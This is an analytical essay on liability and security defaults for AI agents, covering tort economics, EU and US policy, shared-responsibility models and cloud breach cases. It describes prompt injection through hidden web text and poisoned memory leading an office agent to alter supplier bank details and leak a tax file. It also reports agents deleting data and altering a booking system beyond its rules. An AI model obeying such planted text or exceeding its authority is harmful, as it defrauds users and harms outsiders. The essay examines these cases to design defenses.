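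A default is easier to see than most security features. Buyers can usually learn from the documentation whether memory is on by default, so they have less excuse for not knowing the setting. But they can't learn from it how likely the setting is to lead to a loss, and the vendor may change the setting after the purchase, as Anthropic did with its memory default between August and November.

Small customers usually don't negotiate defaults either. In the example, a customer that paid its $50 share to avoid the expected loss would gain at most $950 a year, which a few hours of a lawyer's time could use up. Customers could save money by negotiating as a group, but each would prefer to let the others pay, since a safer default would benefit even those that didn't pay. A large bank could have the setting changed for its own staff, but the accounting firm's setting would stay the same.

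Outsiders take no part in the bargain. The accounting firm's client does not know which agent the firm uses and has no price to negotiate. Shavell likewise assumes that injurers cannot make arrangements with every stranger they might harm. The vendor and the firm could therefore agree on terms that suit them both and leave the £15,000 loss with the client.

That client could have done almost nothing to prevent the theft, so there is little reason to worry that compensation would weaken the victim's care. Shavell finds that when only the injurer can prevent an accident between strangers, strict liability is best, negligence second and no liability worst. This favours compensating the client in full, but it doesn't settle how the vendor and the firm should divide the cost.

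### Precautions that are cheaper for the customer

The customer is the cheapest cost avoider for many other precautions. Unlike the vendor, the accounting firm knows that one employee's login can release £250,000 in a day and that a shared folder contains clients' tax files. It can lower the payment limit, move the files or use a separate login with fewer permissions. It also chooses which employees use the agent and trains them.

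The case for customer liability is even stronger when the customer deliberately turns on a risky setting. The customer knows better than any court what the convenience is worth to it. If it bears any resulting loss, it has a reason to turn the setting on only when the gain exceeds the $1,000 risk, and no judge has to value the gain afterwards. This works only if the customer knows about the risk, so a vendor that hid or understated it would have a much weaker argument.

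Customer liability is also fairer to cautious customers. Compensating the 2,000 customers that turned the setting on would cost the vendor $2.0m a year. If the vendor raised its prices equally to cover this, every customer would pay $200 more a year, including the 8,000 that left the setting off.

Sometimes a third party can prevent the loss most cheaply. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent's vendor could have tried to make the agent more obedient, and PocketOS could have stored its token more carefully. But the hosting company, Railway, could have applied its 48-hour undo window to commands from programs, as it has since done. That is probably cheaper than making every agent that connects to Railway reliable, and it also protects against careless humans.

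Assigning responsibility for each precaution separately therefore makes more sense than blaming one party for the whole accident. The parties also need to know the assignment in advance. If they can't predict which of them a court will hold responsible, they may all pay for the same safeguard, or each may leave it to the others.

### When the responsible party cannot pay

Liability gives a party no reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. It matters for AI agents because a small company can sell software to thousands of customers, whose combined losses could exceed what the company can pay.

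Suppose the vendor in the example has only $1m and is strictly liable for every loss. If it ships with the setting on, $8.0m in claims will bankrupt it. If it spends $0.5m to ship with the setting off, it will still go bankrupt, because customers that turn the setting on will claim $2.0m. The owners lose the same $1m either way, so liability gives them no reason to choose the safe default. If customers that turned the setting on bore their own losses, the safe default would cost the vendor $0.5m and leave it in business.

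The remedies Shavell lists include minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and vicarious liability, which makes a party with some control over the injurer pay for the harm. Regulation has the advantage of not depending on the company's assets. The deploying organization can also be unable to pay for the harm. A firm with a dozen staff, for example, may not have enough money to compensate all the clients whose tax files its agent disclosed.

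Legal costs weaken liability further. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. A client who must spend £20,000 to recover £15,000 will not sue, and a vendor or firm that knows this has less reason to protect the client, even if the precaution is very cheap.

### Models and proposals for AI agents

Several papers from 2026 apply this kind of reasoning to agents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formally models how much each deploying organization spends on checking its agents' work when it bears a fraction ϑ of what a failure costs society. The best outcome requires ϑ = 1, where the organization bears the whole cost. In a hypothetical case where ϑ = 0.25, an organization would skip a $300 check that prevents $1,000 in harm, because it would save only $250 itself. Organizations also underspend because some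 of the benefit goes to others through shared tools, legal precedents and safety knowledge.

The paper predicts that once failures become expensive, companies will compete on their ability to cover the losses. They would sell an "indemnified outcome", where the vendor delivers the work and pays if the agent gets it wrong. This would give vendors a strong reason to choose safe defaults. It would also bring back the problem of two-sided care, because an organization with a full indemnity has little reason to check anything unless the indemnity excludes losses caused by the organization's own carelessness.

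*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines whether the user or the hosting platform should decide if an agent may operate inside the user's account. If the platform can block agents at will, users and agent providers invest too little in making them work well. If users have full control, the provider spends too little on safety, because part of the harm falls on the platform or on outsiders. Zhang and Xu propose protecting access for agents that meet a safety standard and letting the platform refuse any others. This arrangement outperformed both alternatives in 13 of 14 versions of their model, although they used illustrative parameters rather than estimates from real markets.

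Their model does not produce a single liability rule. They suggest placing responsibility on whichever party is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk, and set out one possible allocation:

| Party | Main responsibilities proposed by Zhang and Xu |
|---|---|
| Agent provider (the vendor) | Actions outside the agent's authorized scope; unsafe automation under the provider's control; privacy breaches by the agent; missing logs; misleading claims of compliance |
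| Host platform | Negligent login or interface security; refusal of valid credentials; arbitrary exclusion of certified agents |
| Account holder | Intentional authorization of a malicious agent; fraudulent instructions; unlawful use; knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Independent certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review; failure to update standards after risks become known |

The allocation does not mention defaults, but it would probably make the vendor responsible for a risky default that nobody changed, as "unsafe automation under its control". The account holder is responsible only for intentional or knowing misconduct, and the accounting firm committed neither when it left logged-in mode on. This is more lenient to customers than Shavell's analysis would be. A firm that carelessly gave its agent unlimited payment rights would not be responsible either, so it would have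 little reason to limit them. Zhang and Xu would support the allocation with insurance or compliance bonds, which would help when a provider cannot pay. They might require providers of high-risk agents to have one or the other before certification.

Legal scholars cited by Shapira and colleagues have also proposed holding developers liable for defective design, and making them give up profits they earned unjustly at others' expense. The two remedies could differ greatly in size. In the 10,000-customer example, the vendor gained $0.5m by shipping with the setting on, while its customers lost $8.0m. If the vendor had to give up only its gain, it would be no worse off than if it had shipped with the setting off.

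Courts also need evidence of what each party could have done. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose judging an agent by its observable features, then mapping how the developer, the companies that adapted or deployed it, and the user contributed to the harm. One of those features is the agent's safety architecture, which they treat as a proxy for the standard of care. A vendor's defaults and a record of who changed them would both fit under that heading.

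People who assign blame may not follow any of these schemes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, examines who takes on an AI system's share of the fault when people can no longer blame the system. In one illustration, the AI has 15 percent of the fault. If the company that deployed it took on that share, the victim would have 10 percent, the company 55 percent and the user 35 percent. If the victim took it on instead, the victim would have 25 percent, and would receive £2,250 less in compensation for a £15,000 loss.

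## Choosing and judging safe default settings

A vendor can often make a default safer at lower cost than its customers can, but someone has to decide which setting counts as safe. Governments first addressed that question for ordinary software and household devices, and in 2026 several addressed it for AI agents.

### How duties moved towards makers

The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) said that too many vendors "ship products with insecure default configurations" and use their market position to disclaim liability by contract. It called for placing responsibility on those "most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes", which is close to Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider. The Biden administration promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability and give companies with good development practices a safe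 harbor from liability claims.

Congress never passed that law, so the policy relied on persuasion. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's main civilian cybersecurity body, started its Secure by Design project in April 2023. Its guidance, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), asked makers to ship products that resist common attacks without extra setup or charge. It also suggested replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safer, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of making it less safe. An agent vendor following this approach would ship its agent logged out and tell customers what they risk by logging it in.

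In May 2024, CISA added a voluntary pledge with seven goals, including getting rid of default passwords and increasing the use of multi-factor login, which asks for something beyond a password, such as a code from a phone. None of the goals covered default settings in general. More than 250 technology companies signed the pledge, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The United Kingdom has a binding rule with a much smaller scope. Since April 2024, regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have banned universal default passwords on consumer connected devices, such as cameras and smart speakers. Each password must be unique to the device or chosen by its user. An inspector can check this by comparing the passwords on two units, which is easier than checking whether a product meets a general duty to be "secure". The rule does not cover an agent that a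 business buys as software.

The American programs have since lost most of their force. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported that Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who helped lead Secure by Design, resigned in April 2025. More than a third of CISA's workforce left or lost their jobs that year, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). SC Media's *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says* reported that Nicholas Andersen, a senior CISA official, maintained that the agency was still highly functional.

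In March 2026, the Trump administration published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026), which departs from the 2023 plan to shift liability to software developers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The strategy promises to "address liability", but in a sentence about reducing the burden of regulation, and it's unclear whose liability it means. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, written for university technology staff, found no new regulatory obligations for them in the strategy or the accompanying executive order. As of December 2026, no general federal rule requires software vendors to ship secure defaults.

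### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires "products with digital elements", which include software, to "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state.

A manufacturer and a business user can agree on different terms for a tailor-made product. According to Sorena's *Tailor-made products*, a compliance vendor's guide, the product must be fitted to a particular purpose for that user, and the two must agree to the different terms explicitly. A bank that commissions its own version of an agent could therefore agree to receive it in logged-in mode. The accounting firm buys the standard product, so a clause in the vendor's ordinary terms probably would not be enough.

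The Act doesn't list which settings are secure. Manufacturers have to work that out from a risk assessment, and in July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on how to do so. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that manufacturers must judge risks against the legal requirement for an appropriate level of security, not against their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

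This looks stricter than Hand's formula, under which a party can skip a precaution that costs more than it saves. Training against prompt injection cannot stop every attack, so a vendor also could not easily cite its training to justify leaving every account open by default. However, the guidance is not legally binding, and a court could read the Act differently.

As of December 2026, vendors do not yet owe this duty, because the Act's main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

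Products that reach the market before December 2027 are exempt from the main requirements unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's account of the guidance, says an update can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose or adds risks the original assessment did not foresee. One example is an update that materially alters data flows. Giving an existing agent a shared memory or access to new accounts might qualify. Agent vendors release new features so often that few of their products are likely to stay exempt for long.

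Whether the Act covers a cloud-hosted agent depends on how the customer accesses it. The table follows the Act's recitals and the Commission's guidance, as Addleshaw Goddard and CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* describe that guidance.

| Software | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Desktop or phone app that the customer installs | Covered |
| Browser extension | Covered |
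| Vendor's own remote service, if an installed app needs it for one of its functions | Covered, as part of the app |
| Cloud service that another company developed outside the vendor's responsibility | Not covered |
| Agent that the customer reaches only through a website | Not covered, unless it supports a covered product's functions |

The Cyber Resilience Act could therefore cover a remote agent when an employee uses it through the vendor's app, but not when the employee opens the same agent on a website. The danger to the accounting firm's payment system is the same either way. A separate EU directive, NIS2, applies to medium-sized and large cloud providers but does not directly set security requirements for products. The Commission may issue further guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act.

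Browsers are among the "important" products that need a stricter assessment before sale. According to Orrick, only a product's core functionality determines whether it falls in this class. Atlas, which OpenAI offered as a browser, would probably have qualified, but an office agent that happens to contain a browser might not.

### Evidence that defaults change outcomes

These policies assume that most customers keep the settings they receive. *Do Users Change Their Settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes an informal survey of Microsoft Word users' settings files, in which fewer than 5 percent of users had changed anything. Autosave was off by default in that version, and users Spool interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a good reason, but a programmer had just filled the settings file with zeros. The survey covered only one program, but it suggests that an untouched default is poor evidence of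 consent, because some customers treat it as the vendor's advice.

More rigorous research confirms that defaults matter. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants. Making an option the default increased its selection by 0.68 standard deviations on average, a fairly large effect in behavioural research. But the effect varied widely between studies, many of which concerned choices such as organ donation and consumer purchases, so we can't use the average to predict how many firms would leave an agent logged in.

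The best security evidence on defaults comes from login settings. Multi-factor login was optional on Twitter, which reported that only 2.3 percent of active accounts used it in the second half of 2020. Google switched it on for more than 150 million people and announced in February 2022 that compromises of those users' accounts had fallen by half. Some of the fall may have had other causes, because Google did not publish results for a control group and had started with accounts that already had suitable backup details.

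Microsoft found a larger difference among organizations. Weinert (2022), a Microsoft security executive, reported in *Raising the Baseline Security for All Organizations in the World* that customers using the company's "security defaults", which include multi-factor login, suffered 80 percent fewer compromises than its customers overall. Microsoft had given new customers these defaults since 2019, and new customers may differ from old ones in size, age of systems and appeal to attackers. The comparison doesn't separate those differences from the effect of the defaults.

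Cloud storage gives a less encouraging result. In April 2023, Amazon began blocking public access by default to new storage "buckets", the containers in which its cloud customers keep files. *State of Cloud Security* (2024), by the monitoring company Datadog, found that 79 percent of the buckets it examined had such a block, up from 73 percent a year earlier. The share that was effectively public barely changed, from 1.5 to 1.48 percent. These figures don't show how many leaks the new default prevented, since they cover only Datadog's customers and some buckets are deliberately public because they hold website files. But the default left existing buckets unchanged, and an agent vendor that makes its product safer only for new customers should expect the same slow effect.

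In the example with 10,000 customers, shipping the product with the risky setting off was cheaper as long as more than about 46 percent of customers kept the default. A far larger share of Word users kept theirs. The share could be closer to 46 percent for agents, because an employee notices a restrictive setting when it stops a task and so has an immediate reason to change it.

### What governments advise for agents

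On May 1, 2026, CISA and five other cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. That would rule out the accounting firm's use of an agent in its payment system.

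One scenario in the guidance resembles the firm's fraud. An organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

Under the heading "Secure by default", the agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This helps when an invoice is ambiguous, but it is a weaker defence against prompt injection, because an agent that has mistaken hidden text for its user's instruction may register no uncertainty. Limits on what the agent can access still work in that case, so the guidance also recommends narrow permissions, credentials that expire when a job is complete, and human approval for high-impact actions.

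The agencies address this advice to both vendors and the organizations that operate agents, but do not say which of them should set each default. The advice is not binding, but a claimant could cite it as evidence of what a careful vendor or deploying organization would have done in 2026.

### A checklist of agent defaults

The six defaults below suit an organization that has decided to use an agent for more than low-risk work. A vendor could ship them or a buyer could ask for them. The signs of failure matter as much as the settings, because a safe default doesn't protect anyone if people all work around it.

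| Setting | Safe default | Cost in usefulness | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Off, or limited to entries that expire and show their source | Employees repeat background information | Entries nobody can explain; staff pasting the same notes into every task |
| Logins | Logged out, with access to one account for one task when needed | More sign-ins | Accounts still connected after the task ends |
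| Credentials | A separate identity for the agent, with few permissions and an expiry date | Setup work; some tasks stop halfway | Permissions the agent never uses; stray tokens in files it can read |
| Irreversible acts | Approval from an authorized person | Delay | Near-instant approvals; planted test requests that get through |
| Control of settings | Administrator sets limits that employees can tighten but not loosen | Waiting for exceptions | A backlog of requests; work moving to personal accounts |
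| Changes to defaults | Advance notice, with the old setting kept until the customer agrees | New features arrive later | Live settings that no longer match the inventory |

Giving memories an expiry date reduces the danger of a planted instruction but doesn't remove it. The accounting firm's agent does about 10 tasks a month in the payment system, or one every three days. If memories last seven days, an instruction picked up from a web page could still affect two or three of those tasks. A stronger default would keep memories formed on the open web out of logged-in tasks. Recording each memory's source makes this possible, because the software can then distinguish an employee's preference from text on an unfamiliar website.

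For logins, it matters most when access ends. The six agencies warn about systems that check permission once, at startup, and keep relying on the result after circumstances have changed. A sign-in that lasts until it expires has a similar weakness. If it ends with the task instead, the employee spends perhaps 20 seconds signing in again next time, or a little over three minutes a month for 10 payment tasks. An agent that checks a mailbox every few minutes cannot work this way, so it needs its own login that can read messages but not send them.

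The PocketOS deletion showed that offering narrow credentials is not enough if the easiest option is a broad one. The vendor or hosting company should make the narrow token the default and require extra steps for anything wider. Some jobs will then fail, for example when an agent reaches the last step and lacks permission to save its work. If administrators respond by giving the agent their own login, the default has made things worse. A quick way to add one permission for one job can help avoid this.

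### Approvals that people still read

Requiring approval for every action is less safe than it sounds, because people tire of the prompts and stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93 percent of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone does not show carelessness, but it does mean that a harmful request arrives in a long series of harmless ones.

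People don't ignore every warning, however. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, examined more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption, but only 33 percent of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. The browsers differed in design and users, and the data cannot show which clicks were mistakes, but the gap in click-through rates is too large to support the view that prompts never work.

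Much of the problem at the accounting firm is the number of approval prompts. If each of the agent's 200 monthly tasks involves five actions, requiring approval for every action produces 1,000 prompts a month. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take more than eight hours, so nobody will read them all. If only 20 of those actions are hard to reverse, reading the prompts for just those would take 10 minutes.

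The content of the prompt matters too. An employee learns almost nothing from "Update supplier record?", but a prompt that showed the old and new bank details, and that the new ones came from a web page, would have given the employee a fair chance of stopping the £40,000 fraud. The joint guidance adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

It can be hard to know in advance which actions are irreversible. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for a user in Australia, altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. Whoever writes the approval rules might not consider removing a name from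 a list drastic, so any change to another person's record should probably count as irreversible until someone has tested the undo function.

A delay can sometimes replace the prompt. Railway lets customers recover deleted data for 48 hours, so no one has to be paying attention at the moment of deletion. A firm could likewise hold payments to any supplier whose bank details changed in the past two days. Suppliers with a genuine change would be paid a little later, and the firm would still need someone to check the change during the delay.

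The firm can test whether approvals are working by planting a harmless request, such as one to change a dummy supplier's bank details, and seeing whether the employee rejects it. The firm cannot tell this from the approval rate, because a rate of 99 percent is fine if the rejected 1 percent included every fraudulent request.

### Workarounds and uninformed consent

Strict defaults can drive employees to tools their employer has not approved. Microsoft and LinkedIn's *Work Trend Index* (2024), a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, found that 78 percent of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. The survey did not establish that restrictions were the cause, and many of these employers may have offered no tool at all. But once an employee moves a client's tax file to a personal account, none of the firm's defaults apply there. Administrators can look for unapproved tools in expense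 claims and network records. A sensible response is to leave low-risk work unrestricted, for example by letting anyone do web research with an agent that has no memory and is not logged in to any account.

At a firm with a dozen staff, the administrator may be the office manager, who has no time to study browser permissions. The vendor's defaults matter most to such a firm, so the vendor should make the protective limits work without any setup. The administrator also needs a simple way to stop all agent activity. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of the Australian government's guidance for its own agencies, calls for kill switches, rollback to a safe state and the secure removal of agents no longer in use.

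An opt-in can also shift blame to someone who did not understand the choice. Suppose the vendor ships its agent logged out, then shows each new user a bright button reading "Connect your accounts to get started". If this leads 8,000 of the 10,000 customers in the earlier example to turn the setting on, expected losses return to $8.0m. With the vendor's $0.5m cost, the total is at least $8.5m, against $8.6m if the setting had shipped on. The safe default then saves at most $0.1m, though it does create a record that the customers agreed.

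Judging a default therefore also requires examining how users change it. Anthropic's offer to import existing logins, for example, comes with every site selected. A fairer opt-in would start with no site selected, state in plain words what the agent could do, and apply to one task unless the user extended it. For a payment system, the vendor could require an administrator to opt in, because an employee usually has no authority to accept a £250,000 risk on the firm's behalf. Customers that turn on a risky setting through a process like this have much less reason to complain about bearing the loss.

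Notice of changes should also cover who controls a setting. In older business organizations, Anthropic's 2026 revision of its memory rules moved the power to turn memory on from the owner to each member. An owner who checked only whether memory was on would have missed the change. Advance notice would delay some useful improvements. It should not delay security fixes, so a vendor could tighten a default immediately and apply the notice period only to changes that give the agent more access.

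## Dividing security duties between vendor and customer

Even with well-chosen defaults, someone has to fix flaws in the agent after delivery, remove access it no longer needs and notice when it behaves strangely. Cloud providers divide this kind of security work with their customers through the shared responsibility model, a published list of each side's duties. They now apply the same model to AI agents.

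### How the cloud divides the work

According to the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which means protecting the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers what it puts there and how it configures what it puts there.

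The division of security duties depends on what the customer buys. A company that rents a virtual server from AWS has to update the operating system, secure the programs it installs and configure the firewall. If the company uses AWS's file storage instead, AWS runs the operating system, and the customer mainly manages its data and decides who has access. With finished software, such as an online office suite, the provider has most of the duties, but the customer still controls access and chooses what data to store, according to Google Cloud.

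When vendors and customers share security duties, they usually do different jobs. AWS patches its own infrastructure, for example, while customers patch the systems they run on it. A job can go undone if each party thinks the other is responsible for it.

Under Microsoft's model, customers stay responsible for data, devices, accounts and access management with every type of service. An office agent is finished software, so its vendor would have most of the other duties. But the accounting firm lost its money through an employee's account and the agent's access to it, which are both the customer's responsibility. The model would therefore make the firm responsible for logged-in mode, even though the vendor chose it.

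### Capital One in 2019

The US bank Capital One stored credit card applicants' information on AWS. In July 2019, it announced that a hacker had stolen the personal information of about 98 million Americans.

AWS's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, told Senator Ron Wyden in a letter that the hacker had entered through a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured. Schmidt added that the bank's permissions were "likely broader than intended", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. AWS's model makes customers responsible for both firewall settings and permissions.

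Schmidt also believed that the hacker had used server-side request forgery, in which an outsider tricks a server into sending a request on their behalf. On AWS, such a request could reach the metadata service, which gives programs on a rented server temporary credentials. The technique resembles prompt injection because in both, an attacker without credentials gets a trusted program to use its own.

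Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They wrote that Google had included mandatory protection against this technique since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that Amazon therefore shared some responsibility. AWS called the letter baseless and said the hacker, once inside, could have used other methods. If other methods would have worked, a safer default might not have prevented this theft, but it would still have closed one route for every AWS customer.

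Capital One bore the publicly known costs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, fined the bank $80 million, payable to the US Treasury. The OCC (2020) faulted it for moving major systems to the cloud without effectively assessing the risks and for failing to correct the deficiencies in time.

Victims filed more than 60 lawsuits against Capital One and Amazon. A judge refused to dismiss the combined case in full, and the parties settled before trial. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia approved a $190 million fund in its *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). The fund amounted to less than $2 per person affected, although individuals could claim up to $25,000 for losses and lost time.

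Capital One agreed to pay the $190 million, and the settlement released AWS from the same claims, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. American Banker reported that both companies denied liability, and no court decided whether AWS was at fault. In July 2026, Capital One agreed to pay a further $35 million to victims in Canada, subject to court approval, according to Charney Lawyers' *Capital One 2019 Data Breach Class Action* (2026).

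In November 2019, AWS launched a second version of the metadata service, which requires a program to open a session before it can get credentials. Customers could still use the old version, and AWS maintained that both were "fully secure". AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) set mid-2024 as the date when newly released server types would start using only the new version by default. For almost five years after the breach, many customers therefore had to find and choose the safer setting themselves.

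### Snowflake in 2024

In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to take data that about 165 organizations stored with Snowflake, which sells cloud databases to large companies. Malware had collected the passwords from computers that Snowflake did not own, according to an investigation by the security company Mandiant reported in SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*.

Mandiant found that the affected accounts lacked multi-factor login and that customers had not restricted where people could sign in from. Some passwords were several years old. CyberScoop reported that Snowflake's own systems remained intact. Under the shared responsibility model, customers are responsible for all of these failures. But Snowflake had offered multi-factor login without requiring it, and many customers had left it off.

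*Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, summarizes allegations that the thefts exposed the personal information of more than 500 million people. People sued Snowflake along with customers such as AT&T and Ticketmaster. *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (Grande, 2025) reports that in October 2025 a judge rejected several attempts by Snowflake, Ticketmaster and the lending company LendingTree to end the claims, which included negligence, or force them into arbitration. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether anyone had been negligent.

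Some customers have settled, including the retailer Neiman Marcus, whose class settlement received the court's final approval in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*. In December 2025, people suing over data from the car parts chain Advance Auto Parts permanently dropped their claims against Snowflake (*Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*, 2025). Customers have paid at least part of the cost, but Snowflake has had to defend itself in court despite the division of duties.

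Soon after the thefts, Snowflake said it was "developing a plan to require" multi-factor login. It later made this the default for people signing in to accounts created from October 2024. As with Amazon's storage buckets, customers with older accounts did not get the safer default at the same time.

Snowflake's position looks weaker than AWS's in one respect. Capital One had misconfigured its own firewall, whereas many of Snowflake's customers had left a setting at its default. But a company the size of AT&T has security staff who could have turned on multi-factor login, so its failure to do so is harder to excuse than a small accounting firm's would be. Both Snowflake and its customers could have prevented the thefts fairly cheaply.

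### The main criticism and "shared fate"

After the Capital One breach, Wyden argued in a letter quoted by Compliance Alliance that if several organizations make similar configuration errors, it is time to ask whether the technology should be safer and whether its maker shares responsibility. Snowflake's customers later provided a much larger example of organizations making similar errors.

The shared responsibility model makes customers responsible for whatever they can configure. A provider can therefore shift a risk to its customers by adding a setting, even if the default is unsafe and few customers know the setting exists. Microsoft notes that an AI provider may offer security controls as configuration options. These options help customers with unusual needs, but they also let the provider blame customers for security failures.

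In Fierce Network's *Google Cloud*, two Google security specialists, Chuvakin and Rosenblatt, similarly criticize providers that limit what customers can do to secure a system but still hold them responsible for securing it when the provider could make the change itself.

Google's alternative is "shared fate", in which the provider does more to secure its customers' systems. According to Google Cloud, this includes a secure starting configuration, tested templates with recommended settings already on, and ongoing advice. Google also works with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz, which can use data about a customer's security to quote for a policy. The customer remains the expert on its own data and legal obligations.

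Google's shared fate model answers much of the criticism about defaults, since customers who use the templates start with secure settings. But Intruder, a security company, dismisses the idea as just an assertion that Google intends to take security seriously. Google also competes with AWS, so it benefits from criticizing AWS's model.

The name also implies more than the arrangement provides. A customer's insurer may cover a loss, but Google's description does not commit Google to paying any of it. By Shavell's reasoning, a provider that does not bear the losses has too little reason to prevent them, however good its templates are.

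### A table of duties for agents

The party that can both see and change a part of an agent should usually be responsible for that part, because it can find and fix problems there. The table applies this rule to an office agent that a customer buys as finished software. The last column marks duties that a contract or policy might assign to the customer but that the customer cannot perform.

| Part of the agent | Who can see it | Who can change it | Who should answer for it | Duty the customer cannot perform |
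|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Model developer and vendor, in part; customer sees the results | Developer, by training; vendor, by instructions and filters | Vendor, which may then claim against the developer | Inspecting why the model obeyed an instruction |
| Memory store | Vendor; customer sees the entries the vendor displays | Vendor decides what the agent can store; customer can delete visible entries | Vendor for what gets in; customer for entries it knowingly keeps | Finding a planted entry it cannot view |
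| Login sessions | Employee; administrator only if the vendor provides a view | Vendor sets the default; employee or administrator can change it | Vendor for the default; customer for logins it deliberately adds | Enforcing a limit that the vendor offers only to individual employees |
| Connectors | Customer sees which are on; their makers see the code | Customer turns them on; makers repair them | Maker for flaws; customer for its choice of connectors | Checking code it does not have |
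| Permissions | Customer | Customer, within the levels the vendor or host offers | Customer, unless a narrower level is missing or hard to find | Narrowing access that comes only in a broad form |
| Monitoring | Vendor; customer sees the logs it receives | Vendor decides what to record; customer decides who reads it | Vendor for useful logs; customer for acting on them | Reviewing actions that leave no record |
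| Incident notice | Whichever party discovers the problem | Each party controls its own warnings | Vendor for telling customers; customer for telling its clients | Reporting an intrusion it has not heard about |

The first row is the hardest for the accounting firm. It can look up the web page and the altered bank details afterwards, but it cannot find out why the agent treated the hidden text as an instruction. The vendor may not be able to fully explain this either, but it can make the agent more resistant to hidden instructions for every customer, as OpenAI did with Atlas.

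The firm can limit the damage instead. AWS warns that developers can tell a language model to respect access limits, but the model can't reliably enforce them. It recommends fixed controls outside the agent that determine which tools, operations and data the agent can reach. In separate advice on credentials, AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. That supports holding the firm responsible for a login that can release £250,000 in a day.

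However, the firm can only use the controls that exist, and narrow tokens can be hard to get, as Railway's broad token showed. The permissions row therefore has an exception for cases where the narrow option is missing or hard to find. Without that exception, a hosting company could sell only broad access and then blame customers for accepting it.

A policy might also tell staff to check the agent's memory after a suspected attack, but staff could not do this in Claude's settings if an administrator had already turned memory off as a precaution.

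Monitoring works best when the vendor records enough and the customer has time to review the records. Microsoft offers customers logs that include an agent's prompts, tool calls and responses. These would let the accounting firm reconstruct how the agent changed the supplier's details. Nobody at a firm with a dozen staff will read such logs every day, so the vendor should also send an alert when the agent does something unusual, such as changing bank details during a search for invoices.

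Notice of an incident depends on both parties. The vendor might notice the same hidden text being used to attack 50 customers, while the firm would first learn of the attack from an unpaid supplier. Google Cloud acknowledges that incident duties are often overlooked and hard to define, even for ordinary cloud services. Delay could especially harm outsiders, since the firm cannot warn its client about the tax file until someone discovers that the agent sent it.

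### How the published models compare

The most detailed model for agents comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) aims to name exactly one accountable party for each part of an AI system. It gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database:

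- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud provider answers for keeping different customers' systems apart.
- The application developer answers for the chatbot's safeguards and its access to data.
- The deploying organization answers for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot may access and planning for incidents.

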